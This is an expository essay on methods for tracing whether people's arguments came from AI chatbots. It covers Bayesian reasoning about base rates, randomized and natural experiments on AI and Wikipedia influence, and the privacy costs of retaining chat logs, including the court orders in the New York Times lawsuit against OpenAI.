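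Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will have similar embeddings. In their tests, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than the raw scores suggest.

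Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 answers from newer models compared time to a river. But people have made this comparison since Heraclitus, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often people make it when asked for a metaphor. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a person who writes that time is a river is more likely to have encountered a chatbot.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models with answers from people, using 390 requests in 13 languages and about three human answers to each. Average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque. These averages show that models have a narrower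 range than people. They don't show how many people would make a particular point unprompted, which someone tracing an idea needs to know.

All of these studies compare fresh answers to a question. None of them covers human retelling, or even paraphrase.

### Why it is hard to name one model

If several chatbots give the same argument, finding it in a letter can't show which of them it came from. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. The number would be one if each model's ideas were distinct, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable. The models' answers therefore differ somewhat, but much of the difference may be in presentation.

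Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, scored 18 models on a scale where 1 means that different models' answers are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than answers picked at random. Overall meaning scored 0.905, a measure of shared wording scored 0.341, and the phrases that open and close an answer scored only about 0.1. These phrases are the best evidence of which chatbot an argument came from, but a person retelling the argument will drop them, including the "Great question!" and the offer of further help.

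Even an unusual choice may not identify a model. Most models name cheddar as a cheese, but Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight of Parikh's runs. It also named mango as a fruit every time, but so did GPT-5.6 Terra, which comes from a different company.

### Multiple discovery

Sociologists of science have studied how people reach the same idea independently for much longer. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writes that history records thousands of cases in which scientists made similar discoveries without knowing of each other's work. He argues that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. He found that many people before him had independently noticed this.

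Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure how often convergence happens, which a list of such cases can't show. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that somebody else reached the result first on about 2.5% of research projects, and a study of protein structures found competing teams for 2.9% of proteins. For US patents, the figure was about 0.02%. If an unpublished idea has a 2–3% chance each year of occurring to someone else who publishes it, the chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years is 54–67%. Clancy adds that convergence is more common for ideas people know will be important.

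The rate also depends on what counts as the same idea. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined more than 40 million articles and counted papers as multiple discoveries if they independently displaced the same earlier work. With this looser definition, it found support for Merton's main argument.

An argument about parking takes an afternoon's thought rather than years of research, and thousands of people have a reason to think about it, so Merton's idea of inevitability seems roughly right for the claim that "car parks attract traffic". It seems wrong for the pigeon comparison, because many people could reach the same conclusion without thinking of a bird table.

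### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, shows how much this difference matters. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for and four against, or a probability of 20%. Let $E$ mean that the letter-writer was exposed to the chatbot's argument, and let $D$ mean that her letter contains a certain detail. Then

$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(\text{not } E \mid D)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D \mid \text{not } E)}$$

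The left side is the odds of exposure after the investigator has seen the detail. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, called the prior odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the detail is if she was exposed than if she wasn't. Its denominator is the natural mention rate.

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4, so 200 of every 1,000 people who might write such a letter have come across the chatbot's argument. All the numbers in this table are invented.

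| Detail in the letter | Share of exposed writers who mention it | Share of others who mention it | Likelihood ratio | Exposed writers who mention it (of 200) | Others who mention it (of 800) | Probability of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parks attract traffic | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Pigeons and the bird table | 0.4 | 0.001 | 400 | 80 | 0.8 | 99% |
| The same comparison, if it is also in a popular book | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 80 | 40 | 67% |

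The common claim triples the odds that the writer encountered the chatbot's argument, from 1:4 to 3:4, so the writer still probably never encountered it. The comparison multiplies the odds by 400, from 1:4 to 100:1. Exposed writers are less likely to mention the comparison than the claim, but the comparison is much better evidence because almost no unexposed writers mention it.

The last row shows how easily the 99% can be wrong. If a popular book contains the same comparison and 5% of unexposed people use it, the ratio falls from 400 to 8. A few exposed writers would also get the comparison from the book, but that hardly changes the result. An investigator who didn't know about the book would report 99% when the right answer was 67%.

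The result also depends on the prior odds. If only one writer in 100 had come across the chatbot's argument, the same comparison would give a probability of 80%, and the common claim would give about 3%.

Multiplying the two ratios to get odds of 300 to 1 is valid only if, within each group, mentioning one detail doesn't make the other more likely. Here it does, because anyone who writes about the bird table is already arguing that car parks attract traffic. Finding that claim in the same letter therefore adds almost no evidence.

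These probabilities also measure whether a writer was exposed to the chatbot, not whether the writer made the claim because of it. Among unexposed writers, 30% make the common claim unprompted. If the exposed writers are otherwise similar, about 60 of the 180 who make the claim would have made it anyway. The chatbot therefore accounts for the claim in about 120 of the 420 letters that contain it, or 29%. This calculation still ignores preemption, in which someone else would soon have told the writer the same thing.

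### How courts and textual scholars handle it

Courts face a similar problem when one songwriter accuses another of copying. *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism* explains that hardly anyone witnesses copying, so the accuser has to show substantial similarity and access, meaning that the accused had a chance to come across the original.

In 1975, Ronald Selle wrote a song called "Let It End". According to Casebriefs' *Selle v. Gibb*, he played it two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven companies; eight returned it and three never replied. In 1978 he heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" and thought he recognized his own music. Judge Cudahy recounts in *Selle v. Gibb* (1984) that a jury found in Selle's favour, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, mainly because Selle couldn't show that the Bee Gees had had access to his song. The appeals court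 agreed. According to Quimbee's *Selle v. Gibb*, the Bee Gees also had a tape that documented how they composed their song.

In terms of Bayes' rule, access affects the prior odds, and similarity provides the likelihood ratio. A high enough ratio can make up for low prior odds. In copyright cases, a jury may infer access from a "striking similarity", meaning one that can be explained only by copying, rather than by coincidence, independent creation or a common source. In *Bucklew v. Hawkins* (2003), the Seventh Circuit said this requires details so arbitrary that somebody else is very unlikely to have duplicated them independently. But in *Ty Inc. v. GMA*, a case about two nearly identical toy pigs, the court observed that "identity is not infringement" if the second maker created its pig independently.

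The rule about arbitrary details and the warning about common sources both apply well to ideas. Records of independent work are useful too. A draft about pigeons from before the dinner would be evidence that the friend reached the idea on her own, as the tape was for the Bee Gees. The access test is harder to apply. Everyone who hears a hit record hears the same song, but a chatbot that anyone in town can use may give a particular answer to only one person. Showing that the friend could have used ChatGPT would therefore be weak evidence that she had seen the answer with the pigeons.

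When the original of an ancient text is lost, scholars work out which handwritten copies are related by looking for shared errors, a method associated with the nineteenth-century scholar Karl Lachmann. Two copies can have the same correct word because each descends separately from the original. But if both have the same strange error, one scribe probably copied the other, or both used a copy that already contained it. Scholars give little weight to mistakes that scribes easily make on their own, such as skipping a line. They also watch for scribes who combined two copies, which makes it harder to work out how the copies are related.

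This test also applies to ideas because a false claim can survive rewording. If the figure of 2.7 extra trips is correct, the chatbot and the letter-writer could both have got it from the same study, but an invented figure would have no such source. Merton notes that scientists have occasionally made the same errors independently, so a natural mistake, such as confusing trips per day with trips per week, should be treated as only weak evidence of AI influence.

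Shared errors are better evidence that an AI was involved than of which AI it was. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. The family trees that scholars draw for copied texts can't be used here, because they require surviving copies and people seldom record their conversations.

### Did a chatbot design the tariffs?

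On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced new tariffs on imports from countries around the world. The journalist James Surowiecki worked out that the government seemed to have calculated them by dividing the US trade deficit with each country by that country's exports to the US, then halving the result. For example, if a country sold the US $100 billion of goods and bought $40 billion, the deficit would be $60 billion, or 60% of the country's exports to the US, and the tariff would be 30%.

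People soon suspected that the tariff formula came from a chatbot. TMZ's *Theories Swirl White House Used A.I. to Calculate Newest Tariffs* (2025) reproduces a post from the next day reporting that two OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and Grok all gave the same answer when asked how to impose tariffs easily. Fortune (2025) called AI the "best guess so far" and quoted The Verge, which found that four chatbots gave versions of the formula very consistently.

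Confino (2025) reported in *Trump’s tariff numbers appear to have been calculated through a simple math formula* that a memo from the US trade representative's office acknowledged the calculation. According to Dawn, the White House objected to Surowiecki's account and published its own formula, which Politico thought looked like a dressed-up version of his. The formula doesn't show who or what suggested it, and DESIblitz reported that there was no hard evidence of AI use.

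The matching answers couldn't settle the question because they supply only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. They show that a chatbot would probably have produced this formula if an official had asked for one, but not how likely an official was to produce it without a chatbot. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to turn a trade deficit into a percentage. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* quotes the economist Wojtek Kopczuk, who took ChatGPT's answer as confirmation and called it "exactly what the dumbest kid in the class would do". If he is right about that, a person in a hurry might also have produced the formula without a chatbot.

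Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives the formula 90% of the time and an unaided official would choose it 45% of the time. The ratio is only 2, so prior odds of AI influence of 1 to 4 would become 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Agreement between chatbots doesn't multiply that ratio several times over, because they learned from much the same human writing. If anything, their agreement suggests that the formula is obvious, which makes it weaker evidence of AI influence.

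People's questions to the chatbots also contained part of the answer. In an exchange quoted by the forum commenter af78, the commentator Steven Bonnell asked ChatGPT for an easy method, mentioned the trade deficit and specified a minimum tariff of 10%. A fairer test would have described the government's aim without mentioning the deficit or the minimum.

A shared error would have been more informative. Confino (2025), in *Trump's tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations*, reports a conservative think tank's claim that the official formula used a wrong value for one of its variables. Coincidence would have been a less likely explanation if chatbots had independently given the same wrong value before the announcement. This is hard to test now because newer models may have been trained on coverage of the tariffs. The officials' dated drafts or chat histories would be better evidence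 than any number of new chatbot answers.

### Estimating the base rate

Letters from before the model's release are still the cleanest way to measure the natural mention rate, but a rare detail requires a lot of them. If none of $n$ letters contains the comparison, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. With 3,000 letters, that limit is 0.1%, the rate in the example. With 300, it is 1%, and the likelihood ratio could be as low as 40, which would lower the probability of exposure from 99% to 91%. Old letters can also predate other sources of the comparison, such as a popular book that came out last year.

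The investigator could instead ask people today to write against a car park without using a chatbot. This would capture the effect of the new book, but it is hard to be sure that people work unaided. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Supervising people as they write would prevent that. But some participants may already have heard a chatbot's argument from a friend, which would make the natural mention rate look too high and the evidence of exposure look weaker than it is.

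To get the other half of the ratio, the investigator has to ask the chatbot the question many times, in different words. Parikh found that the wording can change the most common answer. Models asked for a painter in one word mostly answered Picasso, but without that limit their answers more often began with Vincent van Gogh. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, asking for less predictable metaphors reduced the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The investigator should also use the same version of the chatbot as the resident did, if it is still available.

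Sampling the chatbot's answers repeatedly would test the 0.4 in the example, which is the share of answers that make the comparison multiplied by the share of people who keep it when they retell the argument. If half of the answers mention the bird table and 80% of people keep it, the result is 0.4. If only one answer in 1,000 mentions it, exposed writers are less than twice as likely as anyone else to use it, and finding it in a letter is weak evidence that the writer met the chatbot's arguments in general.

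It can still be strong evidence about whether she met the resident's particular answer. If 80% of people who heard that answer still mention the bird table and 0.1% of everyone else mentions it, the ratio is 800. But few people could have heard the answer. If the resident told ten of the town's 10,000 potential letter-writers, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the comparison raises the probability only to about 44%. Proof that the friend had dinner with the resident and talked about the car park might make the prior odds even, and the same comparison would put the probability above 99%.

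## Can AI influence on ideas be measured across a population?

An investigator may be able to estimate how many letter-writers got an argument from a chatbot, even without being able to tell whether any particular one did. This requires comparing people who came across the chatbot's argument with similar people who didn't, and it is hard to make sure the two groups are similar.

Comparing letters from before and after chatbots arrived isn't enough to measure AI's influence. Language models learn from human culture and then help to change it, which is why Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. If an argument becomes more common in chatbots' answers and in letters at the same time, either could have influenced the other, or the news could have influenced both. Other things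 also change over the same period. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports a 24% rise in posts relative to controls but doesn't attribute it to ChatGPT, because search results had also changed and machines had written some of the later posts.

### What a control group shows

Random assignment avoids this problem. In an invented example, 2,000 people ask a chatbot about car parks, and the provider tosses a coin for each person to decide whether the answer includes the argument that the land could be used for homes. Three months later, a survey asks everybody for arguments against car parks, and 12% of the people who were given the argument mention homes, compared with 9% of the others.

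The second group, called the control group, didn't get the argument in their answers, so their 9% shows how often people mention homes without it. Because a coin flip determined each person's group, about 9% of the first group would probably have mentioned homes anyway. The other 3 percentage points of the first group's rate are the estimated effect of including the argument.

Let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if person $i$ would mention homes after seeing the argument and 0 if she wouldn't, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same for what she would do without seeing it. The average treatment effect is

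$$\tau = E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$$

Nobody can observe both values for the same person, which is what makes it so hard to show that one person's belief depends on an AI. But the two groups supply an average for each:

$$\hat{\tau} = 0.12 - 0.09 = 0.03$$

With 1,000 people in each group, 120 of those who saw the argument mention homes, compared with 90 of the others. The argument seems to account for about 30 of the 120, but there is no way to tell those 30 from the 90 who would have mentioned homes anyway. The 30 is also a net figure, since the argument could have given 50 people the idea and put 20 others off it. The estimate is uncertain too, because the difference of 3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 5.7 points.

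Some people won't have read the answer to the end. If only 60% of the first group reached the homes argument, and the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who reached it was 0.03/0.6, or 5 percentage points. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) makes the same kind of adjustment for students randomly given access to ChatGPT, estimating both the effect of having access and the effect of using it. The students also had a second session without AI, which helps show whether an influence lasts.

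A trial like this measures how much a group's ideas depend on the chatbot. It can't show that the chatbot originated the homes argument, because the effect would be the same if the chatbot had taken the argument from a planner's blog.

### Two trials on Wikipedia

In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested whether the encyclopedia influences scientists or only reflects what they already write. They couldn't practically control which chemists read Wikipedia, so they randomized articles instead of people.

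PhD students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. In January 2015, Thompson and Hanley uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. They then compared the wording of each article with that of papers in 50 journals, using papers from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period that began three months after it. They calculated cosine similarity from word frequencies and expressed it as a percentage.

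The later papers were 0.077 percentage points less similar to the articles that nobody could read, because the language of chemistry is always shifting. They were 0.041 points more similar to the uploaded ones. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes:

$$0.041 - (-0.077) = 0.118$$

According to Thompson and Hanley's simulations, Wikipedia's influence amounts to about one in every 830 meaningful words in a related paper. If they had looked only at the uploaded articles, they would have missed about two-thirds of the effect. They found the effect in papers' introductions, results and conclusions, but not in the abstracts or methods. They stress that they can't attribute any single paper to Wikipedia's influence.

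The chemists were writing their own papers months later, so the trial goes well beyond machine paraphrase. But it measured word use, and a chemist may have picked up Wikipedia's name for a reaction she already understood. The trial therefore doesn't show how many ideas people retold.

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that measured something closer to an idea, namely which earlier decisions Irish judges cite as precedents. Law students and faculty wrote Wikipedia articles about 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, which the researchers had matched in 77 pairs by area of law, year and citation history. The researchers published the article on one randomly chosen decision from each pair in 2019 or 2020 and tracked citations until the end of 2020. A citation identifies the case, so it can be counted even when the judge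 puts everything else in her own words.

| Court citing the decision | Average monthly citations per case before | Change due to Wikipedia | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All courts | 0.52 | +0.12 | +23% |
| High Court | 0.19 | +0.13 | +66% |

The figure for all courts is only marginally significant, but the High Court figure is very unlikely to be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues found no detectable effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. They suggest that High Court judges, who have heavier workloads and fewer assistants, have more reason to use a quick summary. The wording of the judgments also became more like that of the uploaded articles, though the evidence for this is weaker.

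The researchers don't know how the articles came to influence the judgments. A judge or an assistant could have read one, or a lawyer could have used one in a court filing. The trial counts the citation either way, so it includes influence that passed through other people but can't show how much of it did. Most of the added citations used the uploaded cases as support or background, rather than distinguishing them from the case being decided. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that people in judges' own offices did at least some of the reading.

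Randomizing articles also keeps the comparison valid when judges talk to each other. If one judge reads an uploaded article and recommends the case to another, the resulting citation is part of the effect. The comparison fails only if the uploaded article also draws attention to the other case in its pair. The researchers checked 26 pairs for citations between the two cases and found no sign of this.

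### AI ideas in chains of people

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people see an AI's ideas mixed with other people's. Their 844 volunteers submitted 3,414 creative uses for five everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Before submitting each use, they ranked a set of example ideas. In the control condition, all six examples came from people. In the other four conditions, ChatGPT supplied a few or many of the examples, with or without a label identifying them as AI ideas.

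Each new idea became an example for the next people in the same chain, which restarted after 20 responses. The researchers planned 175 chains. They measured diversity by the distance between the embeddings of the ideas in each condition, and creativity with a model trained on human ratings of originality.

Seeing many AI ideas made the pool of human ideas more diverse. On a scale where 0 means no difference from the control condition and 1 is the largest possible increase, the effect was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little effect. Creativity scores didn't differ between the conditions. Diversity can increase without creativity increasing because it depends on how much the ideas in a set differ, not on how creative each one is. If ten people each suggest a different dull use for a tyre, their ideas are diverse but not creative.

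In the control chains, the ideas became more alike over time as people built on each other's suggestions. That didn't happen in the chains with many AI ideas, and Ashkinaze and colleagues think the AI's suggestions interrupted this process. In the brainstorming study, where nine ChatGPT users submitted a toy with the same name, people could ask the chatbot for ideas themselves. The volunteers in the chains only saw some AI ideas among other people's, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

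Participants in this experiment had to invent a new use just after reading the examples, so nobody retold an idea from memory. People in the AI conditions also saw new AI ideas throughout the chain, so the results don't distinguish between what they took directly from ChatGPT and what reached them through other participants.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) did separate the two in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* by using machines only at the start of each chain. Players made ten moves through a network in which each move won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept several early losses of 50 points to reach moves worth 400, which goes against most people's instincts.

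The 1,155 human players belonged to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were programs that had discovered the strategy through practice. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They knew some players might be machines but not which ones.

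In the populations without machines, one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, and in the other six it died out. Players in the last generation of the populations that began with machines scored about 229 points more on average than those in the populations without them, although no machine had played since the first generation. Between 30% and 50% of the people in the later generations described the strategy in writing without having seen anyone else's description, so many had understood it as well as copied it.

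The natural mention rate here is one in 600, low enough that almost everyone using the strategy in the last generation must have got it from a machine through other people. The experimenters' record of who learned from whom confirms this, but few real conversations leave such a record.

This is some of the best evidence that an AI's idea can persist among people after the AI is gone, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Players could see which strategies scored best, and when Brinkmann and colleagues simulated players who learned from someone at random, the machines' lasting advantage disappeared. People who hear an argument about car parks have no such scores to guide them. The players also copied moves they had just watched, so the result covers human imitation, which preserves a strategy better than retelling from memory would preserve an argument.

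### Outages and Italy's ban

Sometimes an accident or a government creates the comparison, which is called a natural experiment. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages. SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng is a professor, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages in 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. The drop remained on days without news about the companies, and a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, found nothing significant.

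These studies depend on knowing exactly when a service was down and for whom. *AIDA* (2026), a register of AI outages, criticizes earlier work for relying on one provider's status page without separating developer tools from public chatbots. Counting raw reports can also mislead, since one outage may generate many of them. Moonshot, the company behind the chatbot Kimi, filed 35 hourly reports about a single outage in July 2026.

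A longer interruption began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI than the foreign ones, judging by an AI-text detector, and issued fewer earnings forecasts.

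Italy's ban on ChatGPT was far from complete. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that users' output fell sizably but only briefly, because Italians found ways around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. Studies of the ban therefore compare people who had easy access to ChatGPT with people who had to make an effort to reach it, some of whom still had another AI tool.

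None of these studies measured whether an idea spread. They suggest that some people trade or publish less when they can't consult a chatbot, which is evidence of immediate reliance. An outage, or even a ban lasting weeks, stops new answers, but people can still repeat arguments they read before it began.

Studying a change to a website where people make arguments is more promising. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added an AI writing tool. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this as a natural experiment and found that the tool changed the wording of petitions but not their outcomes. A similar study could count the arguments in the petitions, then look for the same arguments in letters and speeches by people who hadn't used the tool.

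### If a provider varied its arguments

A provider could set up a better comparison by varying its chatbot's answers. It might choose two sound arguments against car parks that few people make, for instance that the land could be used for homes and that rain runs off tarmac and can flood nearby streets. The chatbot would mention homes in a randomly chosen half of the towns and flooding in the other half. Everybody would get an accurate answer, and each argument would serve as the control for the other.

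A few months later, people who didn't know which town had received which argument would count the letters in local newspapers that made each one. They could recognize the homes argument in any wording, so the trial wouldn't depend on a watermark or a surviving phrase. If 12% of letters mentioned homes in towns where the chatbot had mentioned them, and 9% did in the other towns, the effect would again be 3 percentage points.

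That figure would include people who had pasted the chatbot's answer into their letters. To look for retelling, the provider could identify residents who don't use chatbots before the trial, and survey them afterwards. If more of them mentioned homes in the towns where the chatbot did, and they really had stayed away from chatbots, the argument must have reached them through other people or something they read. No study discussed here has tried this.

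### When the control group hears the argument

The coin-toss example at the start of this section left out the possibility that people in the two groups know each other. If those who saw the homes argument repeat it to friends in the control group, the control group's figure might rise from 9% to 10%. The estimate would then fall from 3 points to 2, even though the chatbot had influenced more people. This is called spillover, and it is a particular problem here because the retelling that researchers want to study also distorts the comparison.

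Randomizing whole towns keeps most friends in the same group. The provider could also randomize twice, first choosing the towns where the chatbot may give the argument and then choosing which users there will see it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Share who mention homes |
|---|---|
| People who saw the argument | 12% |
| People in the same towns who didn't see it | 10% |
| People in towns where the chatbot never gave it | 9% |

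The first two rows differ by only 2 points. Compared with the third row, the difference is 3 points for the people who saw the argument and 1 point for their neighbours. That 1 point is the spillover, the closest thing to a measurement of how far people pass on a chatbot's argument. It would include the effect of forwarded screenshots as well as conversations, and it would be too low if people in the control towns read the argument in letters to a national newspaper.

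Spillover can also happen within one person. Ashkinaze and colleagues kept AI ideas out of the examples in their control chains, but they assigned each volunteer all five conditions in turn. So someone could see ChatGPT's ideas for a shoe and then suggest a use for a tyre in a control chain. If that person carried over a habit of thought, the conditions would look more alike.

### How many people would it take?

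A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who mention the idea. Detecting 12% against 9% takes about 1,600 people per group. Detecting the spillover, 10% against 9%, takes about 13,500.

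Assigning whole towns increases these numbers, because neighbours read the same newspaper and share the same arguments. With $m$ people surveyed per town and a correlation $\rho$ between the answers of people in the same town, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 200 people per town and a correlation of only 0.02, that factor is almost 5. Detecting the 3-point effect would then require about 40 towns per group, and detecting the 1-point spillover would require about 340.

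The effect also shrinks if few people see the argument. Thompson and Hanley ran a second experiment with 45 econometrics articles, but the chemistry articles had attracted more than 30 times as many views, and the second experiment was too weak to be useful. Most residents of a town will never ask a chatbot about parking, so a provider would do better to choose a subject that many people ask about. Careful design also helps. In the Irish trial, matching court cases in pairs reduced the random differences between the groups. Brinkmann and colleagues used pilot data to simulate their experiment and decide how many populations they needed. With 15 populations of each kind, they detected the predicted effect in 957 of 1,000 simulated runs.

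### Who has to agree?

Ashkinaze and colleagues' volunteers consented to take part, knowing that they would see ideas from AI and that later participants might see theirs, and a university ethics board had approved the study. A trial across towns would be harder to justify. A chatbot's users could agree in advance to receive varied answers, but the friends they talk to couldn't, and the spillover estimate depends on those friends. Including only users who opt in would respect more people's choices, but fewer people would see the argument, which would make the effect harder to detect.

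The Irish trial shows that outsiders can have a lot at stake. If a Wikipedia article led a judge to rely on a precedent, that could affect the people whose case she was deciding, even if they had never heard of the experiment.

As with planted details, the trial wouldn't be neutral even if both arguments were true, because one of them could sway a council vote. To reduce that risk, the provider could test both arguments on paid volunteers first, drop the pair if one is clearly more persuasive, and leave out towns where a decision is due.

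## What does keeping the records for tracing cost in privacy?

Nobody can find the resident's conversation about the car park unless the provider has kept it, and the provider can't tell in advance which conversations will matter. So to trace one argument about parking, it has to keep everybody's conversations, including the ones about illnesses, debts and failing marriages.

An archive for tracing needs the chatbot's answers and the time of each one. An investigator compares the answers with the letter and rules out any that came after it. The investigator can use the account to find the resident, and can learn about the dinner through her. The prompt shows whether she or the chatbot brought up the pigeons.

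The provider could leave some of this out, but the archive would then prove less. Without account records, the provider could show that the chatbot once gave somebody such an answer, but not that this person knew the letter-writer. Without prompts, it couldn't tell whether people got an idea from the chatbot or brought the idea to it. Omitting the prompts also gives users only limited protection, because chatbots often restate the question. An answer that begins "Since you haven't told your husband about the loan" reveals most of what the user typed.

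The archive would also have to last for years, since someone might remember the bird table at the next public inquiry or put it in a book. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers would take up 5 terabytes a month. At that rate, ten years of answers would take up 600 terabytes, and a large company could afford to store many times that.

### How long providers keep conversations

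Providers set their retention rules to run the service, improve their models and catch abuse, not to trace ideas. These were the main rules for personal accounts in the policies that three companies published in late 2025. The companies revise these policies often.

| Chatbot | Conversations the user keeps | Conversations the user deletes | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |
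| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them; up to five years for training if the user agrees | Gone within 30 days | Up to two years if they break the usage policy |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Gone from the user's account | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |

If the resident never deletes her ChatGPT conversation, the car-park answer may stay in her account for years. If she deletes it, the newspaper has about a month to trace it. People with something to hide are presumably more likely to delete their chats, so these rules preserve the car-park answer better than a propagandist's drafts. Google separates reviewed Gemini conversations from users' accounts, so those records could show what Gemini wrote but not who received it.

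A provider can also keep a conversation in a form that is hard to search. In a July 2026 court filing, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes *The New York Times*, state that OpenAI puts its output logs in searchable "30-day tables" before deleting them or compressing them for longer storage. If that is right, a conversation that OpenAI keeps may still be much harder to find after a month.

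### The order to stop deleting

That filing comes from the largest public fight so far over a chatbot's records. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news organizations brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced or used their work.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" of OpenAI's output logs, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said it would do either. In her *Order* (2025) of 13 May, Wang therefore told it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

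OpenAI challenged the order to preserve user data and lost. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may have been, but people also delete chats to keep them private from others who share their computer.

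Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the preservation order ended in September 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October, but it still had to keep what it had already saved. For about four and a half months, a court in New York required OpenAI to keep conversations that people around the world thought they had deleted. Whether OpenAI kept them is now in dispute.

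### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) described one way to do this, n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words. That suits copied news articles, but it would miss most paraphrases and nearly every retelling.

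Wang decided that OpenAI should hand over the whole sample. In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, she wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why two safeguards weren't enough: its own removal of identifying details from the logs, and a protective order that limits what the other side may do with evidence. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that she also relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext", and she turned the request down.

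Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Even logs with none of the newspapers' content could matter, because they might bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. OpenAI had compared the logs with wiretapped phone calls from an earlier case. Stein thought the privacy interest in chats was weaker, because users had voluntarily given them to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.

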